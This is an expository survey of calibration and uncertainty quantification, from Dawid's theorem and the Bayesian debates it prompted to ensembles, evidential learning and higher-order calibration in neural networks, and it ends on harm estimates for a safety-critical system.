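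In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985), Dawid proves that two series of forecasts that both meet a demanding standard of this kind must eventually agree. If one forecaster's probability of rain kept exceeding the other's by 0.1, an examiner could pick just those days, and the frequency of rain on them could not match both forecasters' averages. Dawid treats the agreed values as objective probabilities, though they depend on what information the forecasters use. Höltgen objects that Dawid's definition assumes that averages converge over infinite sequences, which in effect presupposes frequentist probabilities.

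Dawid found his theorem troubling. Suppose that on 80 of 100 days the temperature exceeds the median of the forecaster's distribution. By her own probabilities, this had an even chance of happening each day, independently of the other days, so the chance of 80 or more such days was less than one in a billion. She must still treat the result as a coincidence. She can't correct her next forecast without contradicting herself, because that forecast already takes the record into account. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, so a sensible person would allow for that possibility, but coherence requires her to give it probability zero.

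In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane found the conclusion less alarming. In his reading, it means only that the forecaster expects to learn, in the infinitely distant future, all that anyone can learn about the next day's rain. Because the conclusion is about a limit, no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts it. He also doubted that anyone could satisfy the assumptions, since the forecaster would have to anticipate every future discovery in meteorology and decide in advance how to respond to it.

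### Sequences that defeat a forecaster

Dawid had left open whether any prior could be calibrated no matter what happened. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that none can. For any prior, each day's chance of rain could depend on the forecast and always differ from it. Among days with the same forecast, the frequency of rain would then approach a value other than the one forecast.

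Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013) gives a simpler version that uses the strategy of Foster and Vohra's adversary, with snow only on days when the forecast is below 50%. Against a forecaster with a flat prior, the weather simply alternates. Her first forecast is 1/2, so the day stays dry. Her second is 1/3, so it snows. Her third is 1/2, so the day is dry again, and her fourth is 2/5, so it snows again. It snows every time her forecast is below 50% and never when it is exactly 50%. A forecaster whose prior gave enough weight to alternating weather would soon learn to predict it, but some other sequence would make her forecasts miscalibrated too.

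One reply to Oakes is to randomise the forecasts, as Foster and Vohra did. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) notes that very little randomness may be enough, and describes forecasts rounded at random to points on an evenly spaced grid. But a forecast that depends on a random draw is no longer simply the forecaster's degree of belief, so this reply shows how to achieve calibration without showing how a Bayesian could be sure of it.

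Forecasters can also fail on weather that wasn't designed to spoil their particular forecasts. According to Belot, Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that every forecasting method fails on uncountably many sequences, and that there are uncountably many sequences on which all computable methods fail. Schervish concluded that failure is as normal as success. Dawid replied that these sequences must still be rare in some sense, because every Bayesian whose forecasts are computable gives them a total probability of zero.

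Belot's 2013 paper challenges that reply with a different measure of rarity. Two players take turns adding a finite string of days to a weather record. Player 1 wants a given forecaster to be calibrated on the finished, infinite record, and player 2 wants the opposite. Player 2 can always win by adding days on which it snows exactly when the forecast is below 50%. After the first 1,000 days, about 3,000 such days are enough to push the average error beyond 0.25 in size, either for forecasts below 50% or for the rest. Player 2 can do this on every turn, so the two averages never both settle at zero. Mathematicians call a set "meagre" if player 2 can always keep the record out of it, and they often describe everything outside a meagre set as typical, so in this sense a forecaster typically fails to be calibrated.

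In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Belot draws a similar conclusion from theorems about Bayesians converging to the truth ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). He argues that Bayesianism requires a kind of arrogance, because Bayesians must be certain of success at tasks where failure is typical. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) extends the mathematics to several other problems of learning patterns and finds that failure is far more common than success in each.

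Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), reply that this standard of modesty defeats itself. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, player 2 can add 9,000 heads to bring the frequency of heads to at least 90%, and can later add enough tails to bring it down to 10%. The set of sequences in which the frequency settles at 50% is therefore meagre too. In a typical sequence, the frequency swings between values near 0 and values near 1 forever. Someone who gave probability zero to every meagre set would have to be certain of those swings, and no evidence could change her mind. Belot never states this rule; Cisewski and colleagues infer it from his examples. Their argument still undermines his use of "typical", which would make a fair coin's ordinary behaviour atypical, but it gives the Bayesian no positive reason to be certain that she is calibrated.

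Other philosophers would relax the requirements on a Bayesian instead. Theorems about convergence to the truth normally assume countable additivity, which means that the probability that some event in an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. In *Bayesian Humility*, Elga (2016) points out that someone who rejects this rule may doubt that her opinions will converge to the truth. Ruobin Gong and colleagues reply that the modest opinions Elga describes allow something worse, growing certainty in a false hypothesis. *For Bayesians Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* proposes using a range of probabilities instead of a single number, on the grounds that Belot's argument does not apply neatly to such ranges.

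Belot sees no special problem for practising statisticians, because their work has little to do with calibration over an infinite sequence. They face a more manageable form of the difficulty, which is that a prior and a model may not suit the data, and they cannot detect this from the Bayesian calculation alone.

### Bayesian inference with frequentist checks

Dawid's own response was to treat a personal probability distribution as engineers treat a medical diagnosis program, which they use while it works and change when its predictions conflict with the facts. He admitted that this breaks the rules of coherence and does not guarantee better forecasts, but he saw no way to avoid it. *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (2004) combines de Finetti's personal probabilities with Karl Popper's view that scientific theories must face tests that could refute them.

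Statisticians had been moving towards a similar compromise. On a strict view, once a Bayesian has chosen a model and a prior, every inference follows automatically. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, argues that an applied Bayesian also needs to calculate how often things would happen. Roderick Little calls the resulting approach calibrated Bayes. In *Calibrated Bayes Inference*, he explains that the inferences are Bayesian, but the statistician chooses a model that gives them good frequency properties. *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* adds that the checks should cover realistic situations more general than the ones the model assumes, since a procedure is almost bound to pass when its own assumptions hold.

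For the 200 images of kind C, 20 of which contain pedestrians, a flat prior gives a posterior with a mean of 0.104 and a standard deviation of 0.021. Suppose the images come from ten video clips of 20 images each, with ten pedestrian images in each of two clips and none in the other eight. To run such a check, an analyst can repeatedly draw a frequency from the posterior, simulate 200 independent images, and divide them into ten clips. On average, about one of the ten simulated clips has no pedestrians, compared with eight in the real data.

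The model's assumption that the images are independent is therefore wrong. The posterior mean is still a reasonable estimate, but the posterior is too narrow. If we treat the ten clips as the independent observations, the standard error is about 0.067, three times the posterior's standard deviation. The flat prior did not cause this problem, and no other prior on θ would have fixed it. A reliability diagram for images from the same clips might not have shown it either.

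By some definitions this compromise is incoherent, because the analyst changes the model after seeing data that had a very low probability under it. Draper nevertheless holds that all Bayesian work needs both coherence and calibration. Kadane gives the example of a coherent person who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one. Only comparing her forecasts with the weather would show that she was wrong.

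### Approximate Bayesian methods for networks

In principle, the method in the beta example could also work for a neural network. The developer would put a prior on the network's parameters, which may number in the millions or more, and average the network's output over all parameter values, weighted by their posterior probability. In practice, nobody can calculate this average exactly. Ordinary training looks for a single set of parameters. If the loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty on large parameters, the set that minimizes it is the highest point of the posterior under a bell-shaped prior. This set alone doesn't show how wide the posterior is.

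An ensemble approximates the average with a few networks, often five to ten. The developer trains each one from a different random starting point and averages their outputs. If the networks end up with different parameter values that all fit the pool well, they serve as a rough sample from the posterior.

How well an ensemble's networks sample the posterior depends on why they differ. Suppose each network can give the three kinds of road image separate probabilities but cannot tell images of the same kind apart. Every network that reaches the lowest loss then outputs 0.1 for kind C, whatever its starting point, so the networks agree exactly even though the posterior for that frequency has a standard deviation of 0.021. Training each network on its own random resample of the pool would produce about the right spread in this simple case, but each network would then be training on altered data.

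Dropout takes less computation because it needs only one network. During training, it switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, which discourages memorizing. Developers normally turn it off after training. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the network many times on the same input, and averaging the outputs. They showed that this approximates Bayesian inference with a particular, restricted form of posterior. The spread of the outputs depends partly on the share of units the developer chooses to switch off. If that share stays fixed, the spread need not shrink as the pool grows, whereas the posterior in the beta example narrows steadily.

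Even an exact posterior can mislead if the model is misspecified, meaning that none of its candidate hypotheses is true. Suppose a Bayesian considers only two frequencies, 0.9 and 0.3, and initially finds them equally plausible, but the true frequency is 0.6. After 100 images, 60 of them with a pedestrian, her posterior odds are about 150,000 to 1 in favour of 0.3. She is now almost certain that pedestrians appear in 30% of new images, when they appear in 60%. More data only make her more certain, because 0.3 fits the labels better than 0.9 and she does not consider 0.6.

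Logistic regression on the two overlapping ranges has the same defect. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting curve, which is miscalibrated.

### No free uncertainty

Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position*, subtitled *There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, turn these difficulties into a general case against taking a network's posterior at face value. They begin with a known result that describes Bayes's theorem as the solution to an optimization problem. Among all possible ways p of weighting the candidate models, the posterior is the one that minimizes

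(average loss under p) + (divergence of p from the prior),

where the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the same quantity as cross-entropy summed over the pool, and the divergence is a standard measure of how far p has moved from the prior. With the candidates 0.9 and 0.3 and one image that shows a pedestrian, the minimum puts a weight of 0.75 on the first and 0.25 on the second. Bayes's theorem gives the same numbers.

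Melev and Kauermann argue that nothing in this procedure measures uncertainty. They would describe the result as an ensemble with 75% of its weight on 0.9, not as a 75% chance that 0.9 is the true frequency. Someone would have to check a statement about the ensemble before it could be treated as a statement about the world.

For small models, Bayesian intervals often have the coverage a frequentist would want. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem applies to models with a fixed number of parameters, one setting of which is true. Under mild conditions, the posterior approaches a bell curve around the best-fitting value as data accumulate, and the intervals' actual coverage approaches their stated coverage. If 2,700 of 3,000 images show pedestrians, the posterior standard deviation of the proportion and its frequentist standard error both round to 0.0055. But modern networks often have at least as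 many parameters as training examples. The prior then continues to influence the posterior, there is little guidance on how to choose it, and there may be no true parameter setting for the posterior to approach.

They also cite a 2020 study by Florian Wenzel and colleagues, which found that Bayesian neural networks predicted better when the researchers counted the evidence more than once. For kind C, counting each of the 200 images ten times would shrink the posterior's standard deviation from 0.021 to 0.007 without any new images. If the model and prior were right, overcounting could only make predictions worse on average. The improvement in the study therefore suggests that the model, the prior, or both were wrong.

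As a remedy, Melev and Kauermann propose judging a prior by the coverage of the prediction intervals it produces. One measure averages coverage over both new cases and repeated training pools. Another uses the coverage for the worst training pool instead of averaging over pools. They also outline a way to adjust the intervals so that they have valid frequentist coverage with high probability.

A Bayesian can answer the first part of this argument by pointing out that a posterior can both solve an optimization problem and be a conditional probability. If θ really varies as the prior assumes, then 0.9 is the true frequency in 75% of the worlds where she gives it a probability of 75%, so the optimization gives the right uncertainty. The posterior loses this meaning only when the assumptions fail.

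The objection about priors is much harder to answer. Few people would claim that a convenient bell-shaped prior on millions of parameters represents what they believe about road images. But Melev and Kauermann acknowledge that frequentist methods for large networks also have problems. Retraining a network on many resampled pools usually takes too much computation, and the standard theory again assumes that the developer has specified the right family of models. Their proposal is close to what Rubin and Little recommend, but they have less confidence in the Bayesian half. Little would use the posterior as a statement of uncertainty once the model had passed its checks, while Melev and Kauermann would use it only to weight the networks and would take every statement of uncertainty from the checks.

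## What one probability leaves out about the training data

A Bayesian with a flat prior who has seen no images of a certain kind gives a probability of 0.5 that the next one shows a pedestrian. She gives the same probability after seeing 3,000 of them if exactly 1,500 show a pedestrian. Her first 0.5 reflects a lack of examples, while her second reflects evenly split labels. A developer can't use a calibration check to tell which of these explains a model's 0.5, because the check only compares that probability with how often pedestrians appear in the images that receive it.

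### When annotators disagree

Annotators can disagree even about a single image. Developers often ask several people to label each example and keep the most common answer. If six of ten annotators label a blurred shape by the roadside "pedestrian", the majority label is "pedestrian", just as it would be if all ten had agreed. Suppose a model can't tell 100 such images apart. Its loss on the majority labels is lowest when it gives "pedestrian" a probability of 1. If the developers had instead kept one randomly chosen annotator's answer for each image, about 60 of the 100 labels would be "pedestrian", and the best probability would be about 0.6.

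*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) shows that majority votes distort calibration checks too. The study used ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which annotators decide whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. ChaosNLI's creators chose pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed, then collected 100 new answers for each. On about 1,500 pairs, Baan and colleagues compared RoBERTa, a language model they had trained further for this task, with an "oracle" that outputs the exact share of the 100 votes for each answer.

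| Predictions | Accuracy against the majority | ECE against the majority | Average distance from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa after temperature scaling | 74% | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Oracle | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

The distance in the last column is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the shares of the votes. The oracle's probabilities match those shares exactly, yet it has the worst ECE. Its top answer is always the majority answer, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is only 75% because on average a quarter of the annotators chose something else.

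Temperature scaling removed most of RoBERTa's expected calibration error (ECE) but brought its predictions only slightly closer to the votes. It also reduced the number of pairs on which the predictions matched the votes almost exactly.

The title's advice goes further than this result requires. The oracle fails because the check uses the majority answer as the outcome. If the outcome is instead the answer of one annotator drawn at random, the oracle is perfectly calibrated by the usual definition. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) also keeps the idea of calibration, proposing a metric for labels that are themselves probabilities. Baan and colleagues prefer to compare the prediction with the votes separately for each example, which prevents errors from canceling across examples but requires many votes. The standard error of an answer's share of the votes is at most 0.05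 with 100 votes but can reach 0.29 with three.

Even a perfect match with the votes may not be what a developer wants. The blurred shape either is a pedestrian or isn't, and the same shadow may have misled all six annotators who thought they saw one. For sentence pairs, where the answer can depend on how people read a word, the votes may be the best available standard. Baan and colleagues add that some disagreement is only noise from careless annotators, which is difficult to separate from real ambiguity.

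### Predicting a distribution of probabilities

The votes show how much the labels disagree, but not how many relevant examples the model has learned from. A second-order prediction is meant to convey both by giving a distribution over possible probabilities instead of a single probability. One example is the Bayesian's posterior for kind C, which has a mean of 0.104 and a standard deviation of 0.021. A wide distribution indicates that the probability itself is uncertain.

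Ensembles and dropout produce second-order predictions indirectly, through the spread of several outputs. Evidential deep learning, which Murat Sensoy and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains one network to output the second-order distribution directly. For two categories, the network outputs the two numbers that define a beta distribution. Training minimizes a loss on ordinary labels, as it does for ordinary predictions.

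Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show why this approach fails. A common choice of loss takes the penalty for each possible probability θ and averages it over the predicted distribution. With squared error, a predicted distribution with mean m and variance v incurs, for a label y, an average penalty of

(m − y)² + v.

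The variance can only add to the penalty. Suppose a model can't tell apart ten images in a pool, and five of them show a pedestrian. The flat-prior posterior has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.019, so its average loss is 0.269. A distribution with all its weight on 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Minimizing the loss therefore trains the network to output complete certainty that the frequency is 0.5, whether the pool has ten images or ten million. Bengs and colleagues prove that the same happens with every convex loss, including squared error and cross-entropy. With a concave loss, the best prediction puts all its weight on 0 or 1, even if the labels have ruled that value out.

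Changing the loss wouldn't help. Any loss that compares a predicted distribution with one label gives it one penalty if the image shows a pedestrian and another if not. Take two forecasters who both consider a pedestrian 50% likely, one because she has seen 3,000 evenly split images and the other because she has seen none. For any distribution they might report, both expect the average of its two penalties. They therefore rank the possible reports in the same order, so no such loss can make a narrow distribution the best report for one and a wide distribution best for the other. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman returned to the general question in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023).

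The underlying difficulty is that a forecaster's reported uncertainty about a frequency can't be compared with a true value. An image has a label, and a kind of image has a long-run frequency, but uncertainty about that frequency is a fact about the forecaster. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning to report this uncertainty requires a prior. Melev and Kauermann describe a penalty for distance from the prior, which stops the distribution from collapsing, but the penalty's weight then determines how wide the distribution is. For the ten images and a flat prior, the standard deviation is 0.14 with the weight that gives the Bayesian posterior, 0.25 with ten times that weight, and 0.05 with a tenth of it.

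### Two labels for each input

The argument about the two forecasters assumes that the loss uses one label at a time. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, use X-ray scans to show what a second label adds. Suppose a model gives a 50% probability that a bone needs a cast. Every scan with that prediction may be ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. If one doctor labels each scan, half the labels are "cast" in both cases. A second doctor's independent opinion on each scan distinguishes the cases, because the two doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear ones.

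*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a training method. To see how it works with the road images, suppose that each annotator answers "pedestrian" with probability 0.9 for an image of kind A and 0.1 for one of kind C, independently of other annotators. The model that confuses these kinds gives all 600 images a probability of 0.633. Two annotators would both answer "pedestrian" for 54.3% of the images. If the true probability were 0.633 for every image, they would do so for only 0.633², or 40.1%. The difference, 0.142, is the variance of the true probabilities among these images, which is also their grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues could find only a lower bound on that loss from single labels.

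Johnson and colleagues train a network with ordinary cross-entropy to predict both labels of a pair. They describe the method as letting the model cheat, because it predicts the second label after seeing the first. For the 600 images, seeing one "pedestrian" should raise the predicted probability of another from 0.633 to 0.858. If the model already output the true probability for each image, the first label would tell it nothing new. The reported variance is

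p(first) × [p(second given first) − p(first)],

where each term is the probability of "pedestrian". Here it is 0.633 × 0.225, which again gives 0.142. They prove that a model is calibrated on pairs if and only if its variances are right in this sense, on average over the cases it doesn't distinguish.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10H, for which more than 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. The aim was to predict the share of annotators who chose each category. They trained the networks first on other images with three labels each, then on half of CIFAR-10H, and evaluated them on the other half. They also made a harder version with extra categories and scrambled pixels. The table compares each method's reported squared error with its actual squared error, summed over the categories.

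| Method | Reported | Actual | Reported, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes no ambiguity | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
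| Pairs, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

(Epinet derives its uncertainty from random numbers that it feeds into the network, and SNGP from an approximation to a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that predicts from similarity to the training examples.)

The ensemble shows the problem most clearly. Its actual error almost tripled on the harder version, but its error estimate stayed at 0.014. A calibration check would not have detected the change either, because the ensemble's ordinary ECE was about 0.03 on both versions. The error estimates from both pair-trained networks reflected most of the increase, and SNGP was as accurate when trained on pairs as when trained on single labels.

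An analyst can also use pairs of labels to check a model trained another way. For each held-out input, the analyst subtracts the prediction from each of the two labels and multiplies the results. The average product is the mean squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities. The rankECE measure also multiplies residuals, but it takes them from neighbouring cases, so it has to assume that neighbours are alike. Using two labels for the same input avoids this assumption. Johnson and colleagues use these products to construct intervals around the true probabilities that are valid for any population. Barber's impossibility result doesn't rule this out, because it concerns data with one label per input. The intervals are wide, though. A reported standard deviation of 0.02 gives a 95% interval of about ±0.09, and their demonstration used a million labelled pairs.

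The same idea can separate ignorance from variety in a language model's answers. A sentence may have a low probability because the model hasn't learned the fact or because there are many ways to state it. For the person whose birthday never appears in the training text, the model gives each date a probability of about 0.0025. If it is shown one correct answer containing a date, it should give that date a probability of 0.9 in the next answer. Dividing the first probability by the second gives about 0.003, and a ratio this low indicates that the model hadn't learned the birthday. If the model has learned the fact and its answers vary only among four wordings, showing it one wording doesn't change that wording's probability, so the ratio is 1. For a model calibrated on pairs, Johnson and colleagues prove that the share of its answers that the source would never give is at most 1 minus the average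 ratio.

A test of this limit used a small language model trained on true statements about the digits of π. The share of false statements was usually slightly below the limit. But some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few were around 10,000, mostly for garbled text. Calibration over pairs of whole sentences is evidently hard to achieve.

### Larger sets of labels

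With two labels per case, we can estimate the variance of the true probabilities but not their full distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues extend the method to any number of labels. A model is higher-order calibrated if, among the cases that receive the same second-order prediction, the true probabilities have the predicted distribution. For images of kinds A and C, which the model confuses, the right prediction is a two-thirds chance that the probability is 0.9 and a one-third chance that it is 0.1.

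A higher-order prediction, which is a distribution over probabilities, divides the total uncertainty into two parts. If p(1 − p) measures the uncertainty of a probability p, a prediction with mean 0.633 has a total uncertainty of 0.232. Here the average of p(1 − p) over the predicted distribution is 0.090, and the other 0.142 is the distribution's variance. Ahdritz and colleagues prove, without assumptions about the population, that for a higher-order calibrated model the 0.090 equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty of the cases with that prediction.

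This also fixes the constant model. It could keep its mean of 0.5 and predict that the true probability is 0.9 for 40% of images, 0.3 for 40% and 0.1 for 20%. It would then be higher-order calibrated, and its reported variance of 0.112 would show that it groups very different images together.

The method needs more data as the description becomes finer. Two labels per input are enough to measure the two parts with p(1 − p). For two categories, the general guarantee requires 100 labels per input to recover the whole distribution to within 0.1 in the paper's measure of distance. The number of inputs needed also grows with the number of categories and labels per input. With two categories and two labels per input, about 1,000 inputs for each distinct prediction are enough to guarantee, with 95% probability, an error of at most 0.1 in the distribution of label pairs. With ten categories and ten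 labels per input, the same formula gives almost 13 million inputs for each distinct prediction.

Developers can sometimes get that many labels, for example when they train a small model to imitate a large one and can sample the large model's answers as often as they like. In other settings they can't get even two, because the outcome happens only once, such as whether a patient recovers. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be used in such cases.

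Several labels also don't fully measure the effects of having few examples. Suppose the by-kind model outputs 0.10 for kind C, and every such image has a true probability of 0.12. All the images with that prediction then have the same true probability, so the correct variance is zero, even though the small pool made the prediction wrong by 0.02. The reported variance describes differences between cases that the model treats as the same. It includes the effects of scarcity only where they differ among those cases, as they would with thousands of small classes where chance made some predictions too high and others too low.

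### A check that uses single labels

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test of second-order predictions that needs only one label per case. A model is epistemically calibrated if, among all cases with the same predicted distribution, the outcome's frequency equals the distribution's mean.

Hoarau's check is stricter than ordinary calibration because it counts cases where the networks in an ensemble agree separately from cases where they disagree. Suppose an ensemble has two networks. In half of all cases, both output 0.5, and the outcome occurs 70% of the time. In the other half, one outputs 0.1 and the other 0.9, and the outcome occurs 30% of the time. The ensemble's average is always 0.5 and the overall frequency is 50%, so it passes the ordinary check but fails Hoarau's.

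Hoarau also states the condition in terms of variance. If one picks a network from the ensemble at random, its expected squared distance from the observed frequency should equal the variance the ensemble reports. That sounds like a test of the variance, but the proof shows that it isn't. The expected squared distance is always

(frequency − mean)² + variance,

so it equals the variance whenever the mean is right, however large or small the variance is. If the outcome occurs half the time in both groups of cases above, the ensemble passes with a variance of 0 in one group and 0.16 in the other. Nothing in the test shows whether either number reflects what the networks have learned. Single labels can't show that, for the reason that Bengs and colleagues gave.

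In Hoarau's experiments, methods with similar accuracy differed on this measure. On ten two-category tasks made from CIFAR-10, dropout, ensembles and DropConnect (a variant of dropout that switches off connections instead of units) had errors of about 0.01 or less. Random forests, which average many decision trees, had errors of about 0.04.

Part of that difference may come from the estimate. Hoarau sorts cases into bins by the outputs of all the ensemble's members, and few cases have nearly the same outputs. Suppose a bin holds two cases. One member gives them 0.2 and 0.8, and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Each case has a variance of 0.09, but both members average 0.5 over the bin. If the outcome occurs half the time, the estimated error is 0.09 even though the means are exactly right. Individual trees in a forest often vary this way. Hoarau acknowledges that the number of bins needed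 can grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble. In a simple example with two input features, about 200 bins and 10,000 test cases gave a good estimate.

### Far from the training data

All the methods above rely on held-out cases that resemble the ones a model will be used on. The lack of examples is most severe where no such cases exist, and Grefsrud and colleagues tested methods in that situation. They generated points on a plane, each belonging to one of two classes with a probability that depends only on its distance from the centre. Most points lay within a distance of 30 in one dataset and 20 in another. They trained each method on 250 to 10,000 points, then tested it at distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000.

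Four of the methods use neural networks: an ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, dropout and evidential deep learning. The other two are a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, a Bayesian method that also models where the points of each class lie. Near the training data, all six were reasonably well calibrated, and their probabilities improved as the pool grew.

Far from the centre, the two ensembles and dropout gave extreme probabilities with almost zero uncertainty. Evidential deep learning gave erratic probabilities on one dataset, and its uncertainty on the ordinary test cases grew as the training data increased, when it should have shrunk. The Gaussian process returned to about 0.5 with high uncertainty. The mixture method also gave high uncertainty, but its probabilities drifted away from 0.5 as the pool grew, perhaps because of numerical errors.

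Grefsrud and colleagues trace the extreme probabilities to the networks' use of rectified linear units, a common component that makes the raw score change linearly with distance once the input is far enough away in any direction. Suppose one network's score rises by 0.1 for each unit of distance and another's by 0.2. At a distance of 30, they output probabilities of 0.953 and 0.998. At 100, both output more than 0.9999. Their disagreement, which is supposed to signal a lack of evidence, therefore shrinks as the input moves farther from the training data.

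Replacing this component with one whose output is bounded helped only sometimes. In a search over other settings, the networks that reported more uncertainty far from the training data usually predicted worse near it.

On one dataset, the networks' confident predictions at the edge of the data happened to match the true probabilities. The predictions of the Gaussian process and the mixture method had moved towards 0.5 there, so their calibration scores were worse. A developer who chose a method by its calibration in that region would have rejected the two whose predictions reflected the shortage of examples.

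A third dataset had identical classes, so the true probability was 0.5 everywhere. With some settings, evidential deep learning gave 0.5 far from the data, with an uncertainty close to zero. The 0.5 alone looks sensible for a region with no examples, but the low uncertainty implies that the labels there are almost certain to be evenly split. Only the mixture method gave 0.5 with a standard deviation near 0.29, as a flat prior would. Even the Gaussian process gave almost no uncertainty on this dataset once it had enough training data.

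The experiment uses only two input features and small networks, so it can't show how often large networks behave this way on real images. Grefsrud and colleagues suggest using a separate method to detect unfamiliar inputs, such as one that estimates how densely the training data cover each region.

### The dispute over the two kinds of uncertainty

Some researchers doubt that any method can divide uncertainty cleanly into aleatoric and epistemic parts. One objection is that existing methods miss much of the epistemic part. In a 2026 position paper that Hoarau discusses, Sebastián Jiménez and colleagues split epistemic uncertainty into variance, the disagreement among models one might have trained, and bias, the error all those models share. They call current methods "fundamentally incomplete" because these miss the bias.

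On the two overlapping ranges, for example, the best-fitting logistic regression curve gives a probability of 0.79 at x = 0.9, where the true probability is 0.5. With enough data, every model in an ensemble of such models would give 0.79, so the ensemble would show no epistemic uncertainty, though a more flexible model could remove the error of 0.29. Johnson and colleagues found the same failure in an ensemble and a Gaussian process whose assumptions didn't fit the data.

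Another objection is that estimates of the two parts tend to rise and fall together. Hoarau cites a 2024 benchmark by Bálint Mucsányi and colleagues that found strong correlations between them. And the epistemic part depends on the model as well as the data. Bengs and colleagues point out that letting a model fit more flexible patterns increases its epistemic uncertainty, even when the training data stays the same.

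*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) derives measures of both kinds of uncertainty from proper losses. The measures apply both to a distribution over probabilities and to a credal set, which contains the probabilities considered possible without weighting them.

Much of the dispute arises because "epistemic uncertainty" refers to two quantities. One is the distance between a prediction and the true probability. It includes the shared error of 0.29, and two independent labels per input are enough to estimate its average size. The other is the range of probabilities that remain plausible given a finite pool. That range depends on a prior and a family of models, and no set of labels can confirm it for a single case. The division is defensible for either quantity, but an ensemble's spread doesn't reliably measure either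 one.

### When one probability is enough

In *Calibration "resolves" epistemic uncertainty* (2024), Jessica Hullman asks why anyone should want more than a calibrated probability. Someone who must act on the prediction alone can't do better than to treat it as the true probability, and in that sense, she writes, calibration "resolves" epistemic uncertainty. This also explains why second-order predictions are hard to motivate in machine learning, where researchers judge a model by its average loss and need only a single probability to calculate it. Yet she finds the result unsatisfying, because the probability doesn't summarise what the model's developers know and don't know. She values second-order predictions mainly for communicating beliefs and diagnosing a model's failures.

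An author of the higher-order calibration paper replied to her post that true probabilities can often be estimated, for instance from several independent annotators. She had remarked that second-order predictions have no ground truth. Such estimates provide one for differences between cases, but not for what a finite pool leaves unknown about one fixed frequency.

Second-order predictions can also improve decisions, so Hullman's defence of them is too modest. The X-ray model gives a 50% probability that a bone needs a cast. If applying a needless cast has a loss of 1 and omitting a needed one has a loss of 4, the expected loss is 0.5 with the cast and 2 without it. The doctor should therefore apply the cast, whether the scans are ambiguous or the model has mixed up clear ones.

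Suppose the doctor can also send the scan to a specialist who recognises every clear case. If the scans are ambiguous, the specialist can't improve on the 50%, and the expected cost remains 0.5. If the scans are clear but the model can't tell them apart, the specialist gets every one right and the expected cost falls to zero. The referral is then worth any fee below 0.5, but the doctor can't tell from the model's calibrated 50% which situation applies.

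## What calibration can support in a safety-critical system

A doctor deciding whether to apply a cast and a car's software deciding whether to brake both compare expected losses. Each calculation uses the probability for a single case, but calibration means that probabilities match frequencies over many cases. Höltgen proves under what conditions such a match makes the total expected loss over those cases equal the total actual loss.

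### Adding up the harm

Suppose a car drives through a series of scenes without braking. In scene i, the model gives a pedestrian probability p_i, the outcome y_i is 1 if there is a pedestrian and 0 if not, and a pedestrian would suffer harm h_i. The model implies a total harm of Σ h_i p_i, while the actual total is Σ h_i y_i. The two totals are equal if, for every level of harm h, the probabilities in the scenes with that level add up to the number of pedestrians in them:

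Σ_{i: h_i = h} p_i = Σ_{i: h_i = h} y_i.

The result follows from multiplying both sides by h and summing over all levels of harm. Höltgen states it for utilities, which measure how much a person values each outcome, so the absence of an event can have a value too. The sums must then match on every set of cases in which the event has equal utility, and on every set in which its absence has equal utility. He also shows that an approximate match still gives an approximately correct predicted total.

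Ordinary calibration does not guarantee this match. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.2 to a pedestrian being present in each of 1,000 scenes. In 500 of them the car is moving fast, and a pedestrian is present 40% of the time. In the other 500 the car is moving slowly, and no pedestrian is present. A collision causes 100 units of harm at high speed and 1 unit at low speed.

| Scenes | Number | Harm per pedestrian | Pedestrians predicted | Pedestrians present | Harm predicted | Actual harm |
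|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High speed | 500 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Low speed | 500 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | | 200 | 200 | 10,100 | 20,000 |

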